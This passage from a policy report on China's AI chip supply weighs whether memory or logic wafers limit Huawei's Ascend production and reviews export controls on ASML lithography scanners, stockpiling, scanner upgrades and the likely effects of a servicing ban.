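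Other estimates are similar or lower. McGuire's own forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) includes a deliberately aggressive scenario in which Huawei makes 2 million accelerators in 2026, which would still give it only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing output. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 percent. Some difference is expected because that estimate compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's.

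These comparisons use rated computing speeds. They ignore software, where Huawei is behind, and the large systems that link Ascend chips together, where it is more competitive. Huawei also compares somewhat better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory supplies data. If it used only Chinese HBM in 2026, its output would be about half a percent of Nvidia's in computing power but 1.4 percent in bandwidth.

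The total for Huawei is much less certain than the conclusion that it is far behind Nvidia. The 950PR figure is only a reported target, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". Even if Huawei made twice as many accelerators as the median estimate, with the same mix of models, its computing output would still be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's.

### The case that memory is the limit

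Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC can make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can pair with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They calculate that if HBM were plentiful, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000.

The figure of 5 million 910Cs is optimistic. The article estimated that Ascend would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, but at that rate Huawei could make 5 million only if about 70 percent of the dies worked, a yield Morgan Stanley did not expect until 2027. At a 30 percent yield, 5 million would take about 46,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the article's forecast of SMIC's total advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The article also describes 20,000 wafers a month as enough for "millions" of dies a month, which can't be right for a die of 665 mm², because that many wafers would give only 1.6 million even if every die worked.

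Their main conclusion still holds after these corrections. At a 30 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would still supply logic dies for about 2.2 million 910Cs a year, many times the number they expected Chinese HBM to support.

They also point to the 2025 trade talks, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. This suggests that Chinese officials saw memory as the more urgent shortage, though they may also have asked for what they thought they could get.

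More recent evidence also suggests that Huawei is shorter of HBM than of logic dies. Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and has told some that the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it were mainly short of logic dies. The report relies on anonymous sources, and both South Korean companies say they comply with export rules.

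HBM is now expensive enough to account for a large part of an accelerator's price. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the price of the 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Four stacks of HBM would cost $16,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have also raised their prices, so the shortage extends beyond Huawei.

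### The case that logic is the limit

The American Enterprise Institute argues that logic is the most consequential bottleneck in the long run. In the same paper, it says that China's existing scanners will "almost certainly" be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026. If so, logic isn't what limits Huawei in 2026. FDD Action is mainly concerned with policy. It argues that Washington has little direct leverage over Chinese memory and packaging, while Congress can still act decisively on logic, which could be true even if memory were scarcer than logic dies.

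McGuire points out that the 950 has less computing power than the 910C it follows, which he thinks could mean that SMIC is struggling to make high-performance AI chips at scale. He also says TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. If he is right, SMIC had little experience of making large AI dies in volume before 2026. In the ChinaTalk interview he names HBM as another significant constraint, and he doesn't claim that logic dies will run short before memory does.

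Epoch AI agrees that yield probably explains the smaller dies. But a weaker accelerator can still give Huawei more total computing power. At the defect density in the first example, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies provides the equivalent of nearly 10 H100s, compared with about 4 for a wafer of 910C dies. The smaller dies are a sign that SMIC has trouble making large ones, but they also make the wafer shortage less severe.

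McGuire appears to make a mistake about the memory shortage. He says SemiAnalysis expected a lack of HBM to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 completed accelerators in 2025, but Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. His figure makes the limit on 2025 production look much tighter than they expected.

The supply of the 950PR is better evidence that a shortage of logic dies limits production. Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that it doesn't use conventional HBM. If that is right, a shortage of HBM can't directly explain why Eric Xu said in September 2026 that the number on the market was still not large. A shortage of logic dies could explain it, but so could low packaging yields or a shortage of ordinary memory. Yu Chengdong's remark that China's advanced capacity can't meet demand for both phone and AI chips also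 suggests that logic dies are in short supply.

The amount of logic left over depends mainly on how many wafers SMIC can make. McGuire says Huawei makes more than 50 million phone chips a year, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. The estimate below uses the defect density and packaging yield from the first example. It treats every phone chip as a 137 mm² die made on an advanced process, and each Cambricon chip as needing as much silicon as a 950.

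| Product | Units a year | Wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1.07 million | 4,700 |
| Ascend 910C, if SMIC makes all the dies | 430,000 | 6,700 |
| Huawei phone processors | 50 million | 13,000 |
| Cambricon accelerators | 500,000 | 2,200 |
| **Total** | | **26,600** |

If SMIC can produce 45,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues estimate, it can make all of these and have plenty of capacity left for other customers. If the whole country produces fewer than 20,000, as Nikkei reports, it can't make them all. Using TSMC dies for every 910C would reduce the number of wafers needed to about 19,900 a month, which would still leave almost nothing for other customers.

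So the dispute is partly about SMIC's capacity. Memory very probably limits the 950DT in 2026, since Huawei is already using ordinary memory where it can and looking abroad for more HBM. The limit on the 950PR is unclear. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, takes a middle position and concludes that China can make neither logic nor memory in the volume it needs.

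### What would make logic the limit again

More Chinese HBM would gradually use up any spare logic capacity. At 19 accelerators a wafer, 20,000 wafers a month could supply about 4.6 million Ascend 950s a year, 19 times as many as Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support in 2026. On these numbers, HBM supply could grow many times over before logic became the limit. The margin would be much smaller if only a few thousand wafers a month went to Ascend chips.

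Larger accelerators would use up logic faster. Epoch AI sketches an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China devotes 600,000 wafers a month to HBM and Huawei produces computing power equal to 12 to 18 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes the accelerators are Ascend 980s, each eight times as powerful as a 950, so Huawei would need to make about 3 to 4.5 million of them.

Epoch AI doesn't calculate how much logic that would take. If SMIC's processes become 20 to 45 percent denser by then, and the rest of the gain comes from adding silicon, a 980 would need about six times as much logic silicon as a 950. At the defect density in the first example, Huawei would need 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month for Ascend alone. If SMIC reached the 70 percent yield that Morgan Stanley expected for the 910B, Huawei would need 35,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Better chip designs would reduce both estimates, but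 in this scenario logic could easily become the limit.

Ordinary memory has a similar effect. Each 950PR uses as much logic as a 950DT but no scarce HBM, so Huawei can keep making 950PRs as long as it has logic dies and customers who accept the lower bandwidth. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no later chips of this kind, according to Epoch AI, though Huawei could change its plans if the memory shortage continued. It could also keep using HBM but pair each gigabyte with more computing power, as Nvidia does. Epoch AI says this could move the bottleneck from memory to SMIC's wafers.

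Huawei's phones could also take more wafers. Making ten million flat processors of 137 mm² a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month at a 70 percent yield. Making the same number of folded processors, with two 121 mm² dies each, would take about 6,000, even if bonding never failed. If Huawei extended the folded design to most of its phones, it would use capacity it might need for Ascend chips. Huawei could free some capacity by making fewer phones, but it has so far chosen not to.

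Rival chip designers compete with Huawei for wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to other important customers to give Cambricon more wafers. Cambricon's accelerators also need HBM, so its growth could worsen the memory shortage.

Smaller dies would help SMIC get more usable silicon from each wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei combines smaller dies with advanced packaging. This outlook is more favorable than the firm's view two months earlier that SMIC's N+3 process wouldn't be viable for data center chips. The strategy would also make packaging more important, because a package with more dies has more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

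Memory and logic also compete for lithography machines. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that memory makers can avoid EUV for several generations by using quadruple patterning, and it expects CXMT to be at least as good at this technique as SMIC. CXMT can therefore keep improving its memory without EUV, as long as it has immersion scanners.

Converting an existing memory line to HBM doesn't necessarily require more scanners, though it leaves less ordinary memory for phones, computers and the 950PR. But CXMT would need more scanners to expand its total capacity. Epoch AI reports that analysts expect the company to triple its memory capacity by 2030, adding about 500,000 wafers a month to the 250,000 it had in 2025. If each wafer needs 15 immersion exposures, that expansion would require about 80 more scanners, which could instead process about 166,000 advanced logic wafers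 a month.

A ban on new immersion scanners would therefore affect Huawei's supply of memory as well as logic chips. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would block sales and servicing of immersion scanners and other critical machines to the memory makers CXMT and YMTC as well as to SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

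## Which machines Chinese chipmakers can still buy

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines or ASML's best immersion scanners. As of December 2026, most of these companies can still buy ASML's NXT:1980 series, which made up most of China's recent purchases. Whether a sale is legal depends on the machine, the buyer and the chips the buyer says it will make.

### How the rules built up

Restrictions began with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch government canceled the license for SMIC's EUV machine in July 2019, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The listing mainly blocked items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. Most chipmaking machines can work on both 7 nm and 28 nm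 chips, so SMIC could keep buying them.

The American rules of October 2022 went much further. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025) explains that American companies may no longer send certain advanced machines anywhere in China. They may not send any machine to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips (for logic, the 14–16 nm class or better), and Americans may not service machines there. But the rules left ASML free to sell its immersion scanners to any Chinese buyer.

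American toolmakers also got around the rules by shipping from factories abroad. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and colleagues describe an etching chamber that Lam Research could not ship to China from the United States. Lam could legally ship the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia, even to an advanced Chinese factory, if no American took part in the sale, installation or servicing. According to CSIS, American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times exports of chipmaking equipment from the United States in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024.

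In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Dutch government did the same for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, though ASML could ship some under existing licenses until the end of the year. In October the United States extended its controls to two older scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when the buyer was a Chinese factory making advanced chips.

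The Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for those two types in September 2024. The effect was limited because the American rule already covered sales to advanced factories, and the Dutch government could still approve sales to other factories. In the third quarter of 2025, China accounted for 42 percent of the €5.6 billion that ASML earned from lithography machines, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

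In December 2024 the United States restricted much of the sale of foreign-made chipmaking machines to China. Its rules now cover any such machine that contains American content or a chip made with American equipment, which in practice means every machine. McGuire reports that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories over the next three months. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the rules also restricted software that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning on existing scanners. The rules exempt machines from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so ASML's sales still depend mainly on Dutch decisions.

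The United States has since issued and then suspended one more major rule on who may buy machines, which covered affiliates of listed companies. Its latest export rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and deals with AI chips, remote access to them and the checks foundries make on their customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The MATCH Act was still a bill in late November, when the Dutch trade minister told parliament that it went "far, far too far", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

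### Where the line runs between scanners

The rules separate immersion scanners by dedicated chuck overlay, the alignment error between two layers when the same machine prints both with the wafer on the same chuck. A chuck is the table that holds the wafer, and ASML's scanners have two.

| ASML machines | Dedicated chuck overlay | Position of Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not the test | No exports, since 2019 |
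| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 1.50 nm or less | Dutch license needed since September 2023; in practice unavailable |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i series | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Dutch license needed since September 2024; available to most buyers |
| Older immersion scanners | Above 2.40 nm | Outside these Dutch limits |

The 1980 series is good enough to make 7 nm-class chips, so the 1.50 nm threshold does not separate scanners that can make them from scanners that can't. A factory can also avoid the error caused by small differences between machines by sending each wafer back to the same scanner and chuck for its most demanding layers, but wafers then have to wait for that scanner even when another is free.

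ASML introduced its 1980 series of scanners in 2015, and its Chinese customers have bought them in large numbers since. Some accounts make the rules sound stricter than they are. For example, HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026) reports that practically every ASML system launched after 2013 is on the banned list.

### Controls by country, company and use

A country-wide control, like the one on EUV machines, is the easiest to enforce, because the seller only has to know that a machine is going to China. A control on specific companies works only if the government has listed all the companies that matter. A control on end use depends on what the factory makes, which the buyer can misstate or change after the machine arrives.

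End-use rules also need a definition of an advanced chip, and small changes to it can alter which products are covered. Patel and colleagues give the example of the memory maker CXMT, whose main product was covered by the American limit of 18 nm in 2022. In 2023 the United States changed how it calculates that dimension, so the product was no longer covered. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

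At the SMIC site with the overhead track, a machine can pass all three tests and still help make restricted chips. Suppose the unrestricted building orders an NXT:1980Fi scanner to make 28 nm chips. The machine is allowed into China, the buyer is not listed and the stated use is legal, so ASML can deliver it. A wafer from the restricted building can then cross on the track, go through the scanner and return, without the scanner moving or anything crossing a border. Patel and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which the buyer has a machine delivered to a warehouse and later moves it to any factory it chooses.

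They found similar pairs elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company that they place in Huawei's network, was building a factory across the street from Pengxinwei, which is listed. In Shenzhen, the contract chipmaker Pensun was building next to SMIC, and only one was listed.

These layouts make sharing easy but don't prove that it happens. Patel and colleagues treat it as obvious, though a satellite image can't show which wafers cross a bridge. McGuire goes further and says evidence suggests that SMIC's newer factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, publicly described as 28 nm projects, are working on much more advanced processes, but he doesn't present that evidence.

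An unrestricted neighbor is probably more useful for getting American machines than Dutch or Japanese ones. The United States blocks all machine sales to advanced factories, while the Netherlands and Japan block only certain advanced machines. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm-class production line, has therefore continued to receive Dutch and Japanese machines in its own name. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by 50 percent over the same period.

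In September 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule on affiliates that extends the restrictions on a listed company to any business in which listed companies own at least half. Officials would no longer have to find and name each new subsidiary. The department suspended the rule for a year that November, after the United States and China reached a trade deal.

That suspension is still in effect, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved its end from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the US and Chinese governments, so whether the rule returns probably depends more on their talks than on anything SMIC does.

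If the rule returns, it will cover factories that SMIC or Huawei owns through subsidiaries, but not factories that work closely with Huawei and belong mostly to unlisted investors, such as a local government. It will restrict American etching and inspection machines much more than Dutch scanners because of the exemption for allied countries.

### What Chinese companies have bought

Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, when the United States introduced its broad controls, according to a CNAS study summarized in TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). McGuire's company figures for 2024 add up to a similar total. The three large American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China, ASML more than $11.5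 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion.

Purchases of immersion scanners grew much faster. China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire, and about 90 in 2024.

ASML's sales to China have fallen since then, but less than China's shrinking share of its revenue suggests, because ASML's total sales have been growing quickly. China's share fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to 钛媒体's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026). The company expects total sales of €44–45 billion that year, about 36 percent more than in 2025, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026).

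ASML's sales to China would fall by less than a fifth, from about €10.8 billion (33 percent of the 2025 total) to about €8.9 billion (20 percent of the 2026 forecast), although China's share would fall by about two fifths. The decline in sales may be even smaller. If the 33 percent is a share of machine sales alone, China's share of total revenue in 2025 was probably lower. The 41 percent for 2024 seems to be a share of machine sales, since the American Enterprise Institute puts China at only a little over a third of ASML's total revenue that year.

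ASML's outlook for China has improved. In October 2025, it warned that sales there would "decline significantly" in 2026 (ASML, 2025). By July 2026, Dassen expected more revenue from China than he had at the start of the year, because China's share of sales had stayed at 20 percent while the forecast for total sales had risen. He said the extra demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the Chinese market. That category includes 28 nm chips, so his remark doesn't show how many of the machines will go to advanced production. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

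Chinese buyers may also have trouble getting scanners because of a shortage unrelated to export rules. ASML plans to raise its capacity to build immersion scanners by about 30 percent in 2027, but it expects demand to exceed that capacity. Its customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028. A drop in China's purchases in 2027 could therefore result from the shortage rather than a new export rule.

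### Why stockpiles delay a rule's effect

Chinese chipmakers bought many machines before they needed them. CSIS notes that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS concludes that many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. In August, an executive at Lam Research described similar stockpiling.

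ASML has another explanation for the surge, according to heise online. It says it "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and then worked through a backlog of orders. This could account for part of the increase. If Chinese buyers had wanted 40 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, they would have been 40 to 50 short by the end of 2022, about half the number they received in 2024. Both explanations are probably true, and in either case a later ban would not remove the scanners China already has.

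A ban on new machines starts to limit a chipmaker's growth only when it runs out of machines in storage. For example, a chipmaker that needs 10 more scanners a year to expand and has 30 in storage when a ban begins can expand as planned for three years. The supply of finished accelerators would be affected even later, because each one takes perhaps eight months to make.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will grow from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, that growth would take about 17 more scanners, less than a fifth of what Chinese companies bought in 2024. If SMIC already has 17 suitable machines in storage, even a complete ban on new immersion scanners in January 2027 would not prevent that growth. A ban would be a much greater threat to China's goal for 2030, which requires about 240 more scanners.

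Chinese chipmakers can stockpile machines before a rule takes effect, so steady or rising output in the first year or two is poor evidence that the rule has failed. A longer delay between proposing a rule and enforcing it gives them more time to stockpile. The American Enterprise Institute argues that the Netherlands gave Chinese companies two years to do this by waiting until September 2024 to extend its controls.

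Nobody outside the industry knows how many scanners are still in storage. HardverFokusz.hu cites an estimate that Chinese companies have stockpiled more than 300 systems, after spending about $13 billion on DUV scanners in 2024 and 2025. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's total number of immersion scanners at several hundred, so the 300 probably includes many machines already in use. Counting them all as spare would greatly exaggerate how long China could expand production without imports.

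Stockpiling also has limits. A buyer has to guess years ahead which machines it will need, and stored scanners still need installation, calibration and spare parts.

### Upgrading older scanners

Chinese factories are also improving scanners they already own. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* cites a *Financial Times* report that SMIC and other chipmakers have replaced wafer stages (which move the wafer under the lens), optical parts, sensors and control systems on ASML's NXT scanners. Some of the parts come from scanners dismantled outside China, and independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install them. Export rules allow ASML to maintain the machines but not to improve their performance beyond narrow limits.

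Better stages and sensors reduce overlay error, but Tom's Hardware gives no figure for the gain. It is probably modest, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. As an invented example, if the stage contributes 1.2 nm and everything else contributes 1.5 nm, the total is 1.92 nm. A new stage that cuts its error by a third, to 0.8 nm, reduces the total to 1.70 nm, which is a smaller proportional improvement than in the stage itself.

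A gain of 0.2 nm could still matter because it would take a scanner from just above the 1.50 nm threshold to below it, giving the factory the equivalent of a machine that ASML can no longer sell in China. SMIC has few known scanners of that class. If upgraded machines could print the 15 hardest exposures on each wafer, each machine would support about 6,200 more wafers a month on those layers.

SMIC may gain less than this from upgrading its scanners. A new stage has to work with the scanner's existing software and sensors, and a badly calibrated one could make overlay worse. Many upgrades may only restore accuracy that a machine has lost with age. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one newspaper investigation and doesn't include measurements from an upgraded scanner.

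Upgrades are hard for governments to control. Scanners last for years, and their makers design many parts to be replaceable. Tom's Hardware points out that officials may struggle to tell an ordinary replacement part from one that improves the machine, especially when the manufacturer isn't involved.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

ASML, which makes lithography machines, received only about 30 percent of the $38 billion that Chinese companies spent with the five suppliers in 2024. Most of the rest went to machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein puts their share at about 15 percent. Almost all of the Chinese-made equipment was for older kinds of chips.

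Etching and deposition machines could limit SMIC's output before scanners do, because American companies make many of them and are not allowed to supply advanced Chinese factories at all. SMIC's restricted lines can therefore receive some new Dutch scanners but no new American etchers. Quadruple patterning adds to the problem because it requires extra rounds of etching and deposition. A shortage of these machines could explain the SMIC co-chief executive's remark about missing supporting equipment.

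The gap in etching equipment is probably easier to fill. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take over the Chinese market for some mature types of etcher whatever governments do. Tokyo Electron can also still sell many machines in China. More specialized etchers have fewer suppliers.

Inspection looks like the more serious weakness. McGuire says the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers supply the whole market for inspection and measurement tools, and the main supplier, KLA, is American. A factory with too few of these tools can still process wafers, but it finds faults later. If an etcher that handles 200 wafers a day starts causing defects and the factory notices after four days instead of two, 400 more wafers will be defective. A shortage of inspection tools would therefore reduce the number of working dies even if SMIC had enough scanners and started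 as many wafers as planned.

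## What happens when servicing stops

A ban on new scanners does not affect the ones already in China. To reduce what those machines produce, governments would have to stop ASML from maintaining them. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), written by a pseudonymous engineer who has worked in lithography for 30 years, estimates that 350 immersion scanners are operating in the country. Forecasts of what would happen to them without ASML's maintenance range from a complete stop within a year to almost no interruption.

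### What keeps a scanner running

Chipmakers try to run their scanners around the clock. A stopped machine can cost a factory thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, so ASML's engineers use diagnostic data to predict faults and fix them before they stop a machine. At €2,000 a minute, a day's stoppage would cost €2.9 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore keep full-time staff inside customers' factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

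The light source needs regular replacement parts. It is a laser that sends electrical discharges through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine, up to 6,000 times a second. The discharges use up fluorine and erode the electrodes. A factory can refill the gas, but eventually someone has to replace the chamber that holds it. A chamber that lasts 60 billion pulses would wear out in a little less than a year if the laser fired a third of the time. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply these lasers.

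The lens changes more slowly. It absorbs a little of the light, and the heat distorts it slightly while the scanner works through a batch of wafers. The scanner measures the distortion and shifts parts of the lens to compensate. Over the years the ultraviolet light also damages the glass, and a factory can't repair that damage by itself.

The stages that carry the wafer and the mask have to stop within about a nanometer of the right position after moving at high speed. Engineers recalibrate the position sensors and replace the table under the wafer when wear makes its surface uneven. They also maintain the system that holds the water under the lens, because leaks and particles cause defects.

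Factories do much of the overlay correction themselves. Suppose a scanner prints every wafer 3 nm too far to the left, with a random variation of 1 nm. The factory measures a few wafers and sets the scanner to print 3 nm further right. The random variation remains because it differs from wafer to wafer. If a worn stage doubles this variation to 2 nm, the factory can't correct the increase through the settings and has to repair the stage. On N+3, where the narrowest gaps between metal lines are about 8 to 11 nm, the scanner could start ruining dies long before it stopped working.

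Software stores each machine's calibration and helps engineers trace faults. According to @lithos_graphein, the scanners also generate data that the factories running them can't see. A chipmaker that lost ASML's support would have to diagnose some faults without that data.

| Task | Can the chipmaker do it? | What it needs from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, filters, water and laser gas | Yes | Ordinary supplies |
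| Overlay correction from measured wafers | Yes | Working inspection tools |
| Replacing laser chambers and optics | With trained staff | Parts from Cymer, Gigaphoton or a substitute |
| Replacing and calibrating stages and sensors | Partly | Parts, procedures and diagnostic software |
| Repairing the lens | No | ASML and its lens supplier, Zeiss |
| Updating the software | No | ASML |

The main disagreement is over who can service the lasers, stages and sensors. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) says that only ASML can provide the specialized maintenance its immersion scanners require. That claim is too strong if independent engineers have already replaced stages and sensors on scanners in China, as the *Financial Times* reported. But they did this work while ASML was still available to help with the rest of the machine.

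### Who may service what

The United States bars American toolmakers from servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines there. When the ban took effect in October 2022, American companies stopped site visits and remote support for those factories, according to McGuire. The ban applies to American citizens and permanent residents, including those who work for foreign companies, unless they have a license.

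Dutch and Japanese rules do not restrict most servicing. McGuire testified in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff at advanced Chinese factories, including SMIC's and Huawei's. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* cites servicing as one of the gaps that Dutch resistance left in the American export control system.

American rules already limit some of ASML's work, though. In 2024 its outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, said of the restricted machines, "We can service them, but not with U.S. content", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. He added that this affected a limited number of systems. He didn't list the forbidden parts, but they may include those for Cymer's lasers, since Cymer is a Californian company. If so, Chinese chipmakers have already had to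 run a few scanners without one of the usual suppliers.

Washington has been trying for more than two years to stop ASML from servicing machines in China. In April 2024 the Biden administration urged the Dutch government to stop companies from maintaining sensitive machines they had sold to China before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). That July, ASML's chief financial officer confirmed that the company still had employees in Chinese customers' factories, TrendForce reported. A cutoff was still under discussion in late November 2026, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), though the MATCH Act would impose one.

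The Commerce Department might be able to act without a new law. McGuire and CNAS argue that advanced Chinese factories have probably acquired machines in violation of export controls. An American rule, General Prohibition 10, already restricts work on illegally exported goods. McGuire proposes that the department issue guidance applying it to those factories, so that any company, including ASML, would need a license to service machines there.

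### Where the one-year claim comes from

Very little public evidence supports the claim that China's scanners would decline sharply within a year if servicing stopped. CNAS made the claim in a short commentary in December 2025. It cited one unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert for the statement that ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, but gave no source for its forecast that a cutoff would "significantly degrade" the fleet "in just a year".

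Two later accounts repeat earlier claims without adding independent support, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Three days after the commentary appeared, TrendForce summarized it and attributed the one-year forecast to "sources". In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute repeated the six-month interval, but its footnote cites only CNAS.

ChinaTalk mentions a stronger forecast from unnamed experts, who suggest that all the machines would be inoperable within a year, though it goes on to argue that Chinese factories would not come to a sudden halt. Both forecasts mention a year, but they differ because a degraded scanner might still be usable, either printing fewer wafers or handling only easier layers.

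A similar prediction appeared in 2024, when the Dutch government reportedly planned to let ASML's licenses for servicing its more advanced immersion scanners in China expire at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might become inoperable by 2025 and that SMIC could lose its 7 nm and 5 nm-class production. SMIC instead went on to release N+3, but ASML's staff were still on site in late 2025, so the release doesn't disprove the prediction.

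McGuire gives no timetable. He testifies that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML, but later makes the weaker claim that servicing restrictions would probably cause China's advanced capacity to degrade.

A six-month service interval doesn't show how long a scanner can run without service. ASML sets its schedule for customers who lose thousands of euros a minute when a machine stops, so it has good reason to replace parts early. A factory with no other source of parts would use them until they failed, which would cause more breakdowns but get more use out of each part. The interval also seems inconsistent with ChinaTalk's description of servicing as constant work. Perhaps the expert meant major overhauls, with smaller jobs in between.

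CNAS argues more persuasively that a cutoff would slow China's development of its own lithography scanners even if its ASML machines kept running. China has a limited number of experienced lithography engineers, and each one who repairs an ASML scanner has less time to develop a Chinese one.

### Could Chinese factories manage without ASML?

Most of the people who maintain ASML's machines in China would still be there after a servicing ban. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally instead of sending them from the Netherlands or Japan, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ChinaTalk expects these engineers to keep fixing the same machines for higher pay. They would lose access to ASML's specialists abroad, who still come for some difficult jobs, and would probably lose its diagnostic software too.

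ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made the same prediction in November 2026 while appearing with a senior US State Department official at an event. He said that if ASML left, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. 观察者网's *光刻机巨头* (2026) reports that he based this on the experience of other toolmakers, which have stopped servicing their machines in factories that still operate.

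Fouquet has a commercial reason to say that a ban wouldn't work, because ASML earned about €5.62 billion in 2023 from servicing and upgrading installed machines worldwide. But the claim could also hurt ASML's service sales, since it tells customers that their machines will run without ASML. 快科技 reports that Chinese factories are already building up their own maintenance teams, and argues that losing its customers' dependence is a bigger threat to ASML than a temporary fall in revenue.

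Parts would be harder to replace than people. A chipmaker has a few ways to get them:

- It can stock up before a ban. Laser chambers, sensors and filters take up far less room than a spare scanner.
- It can take parts from other machines. ASML does something similar when it buys back old scanners and reconditions either the whole machine or single parts, as ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* explains. But ASML does this in its own workshops, and a part from an old scanner may have little life left.
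- It can buy locally. ChinaTalk names the Beijing company RSLaser as a possible supplier of light sources and says that unauthorized copies of parts are common in the industry.

The effect of a servicing ban would depend heavily on whether it also covered the laser makers, Cymer and Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the MATCH Act too vague to tell whether they could still deliver once ASML's engineers had left. If they could, Chinese staff might keep most scanners running for years. Otherwise, factories would need a stockpile or a working Chinese substitute within roughly the life of a laser chamber.

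One report suggests that Chinese expertise has limits. In October 2025, TrendForce relayed a story from *The National Interest* that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML DUV machine while trying to copy it and then had to ask ASML for help. The story relies on unnamed sources. Taking a machine apart to copy it is also a different job from changing parts that ASML designed to be replaced, and the people who change those parts every day may be much better at their work. Still, after a ban, ASML could not help if a repair went wrong.

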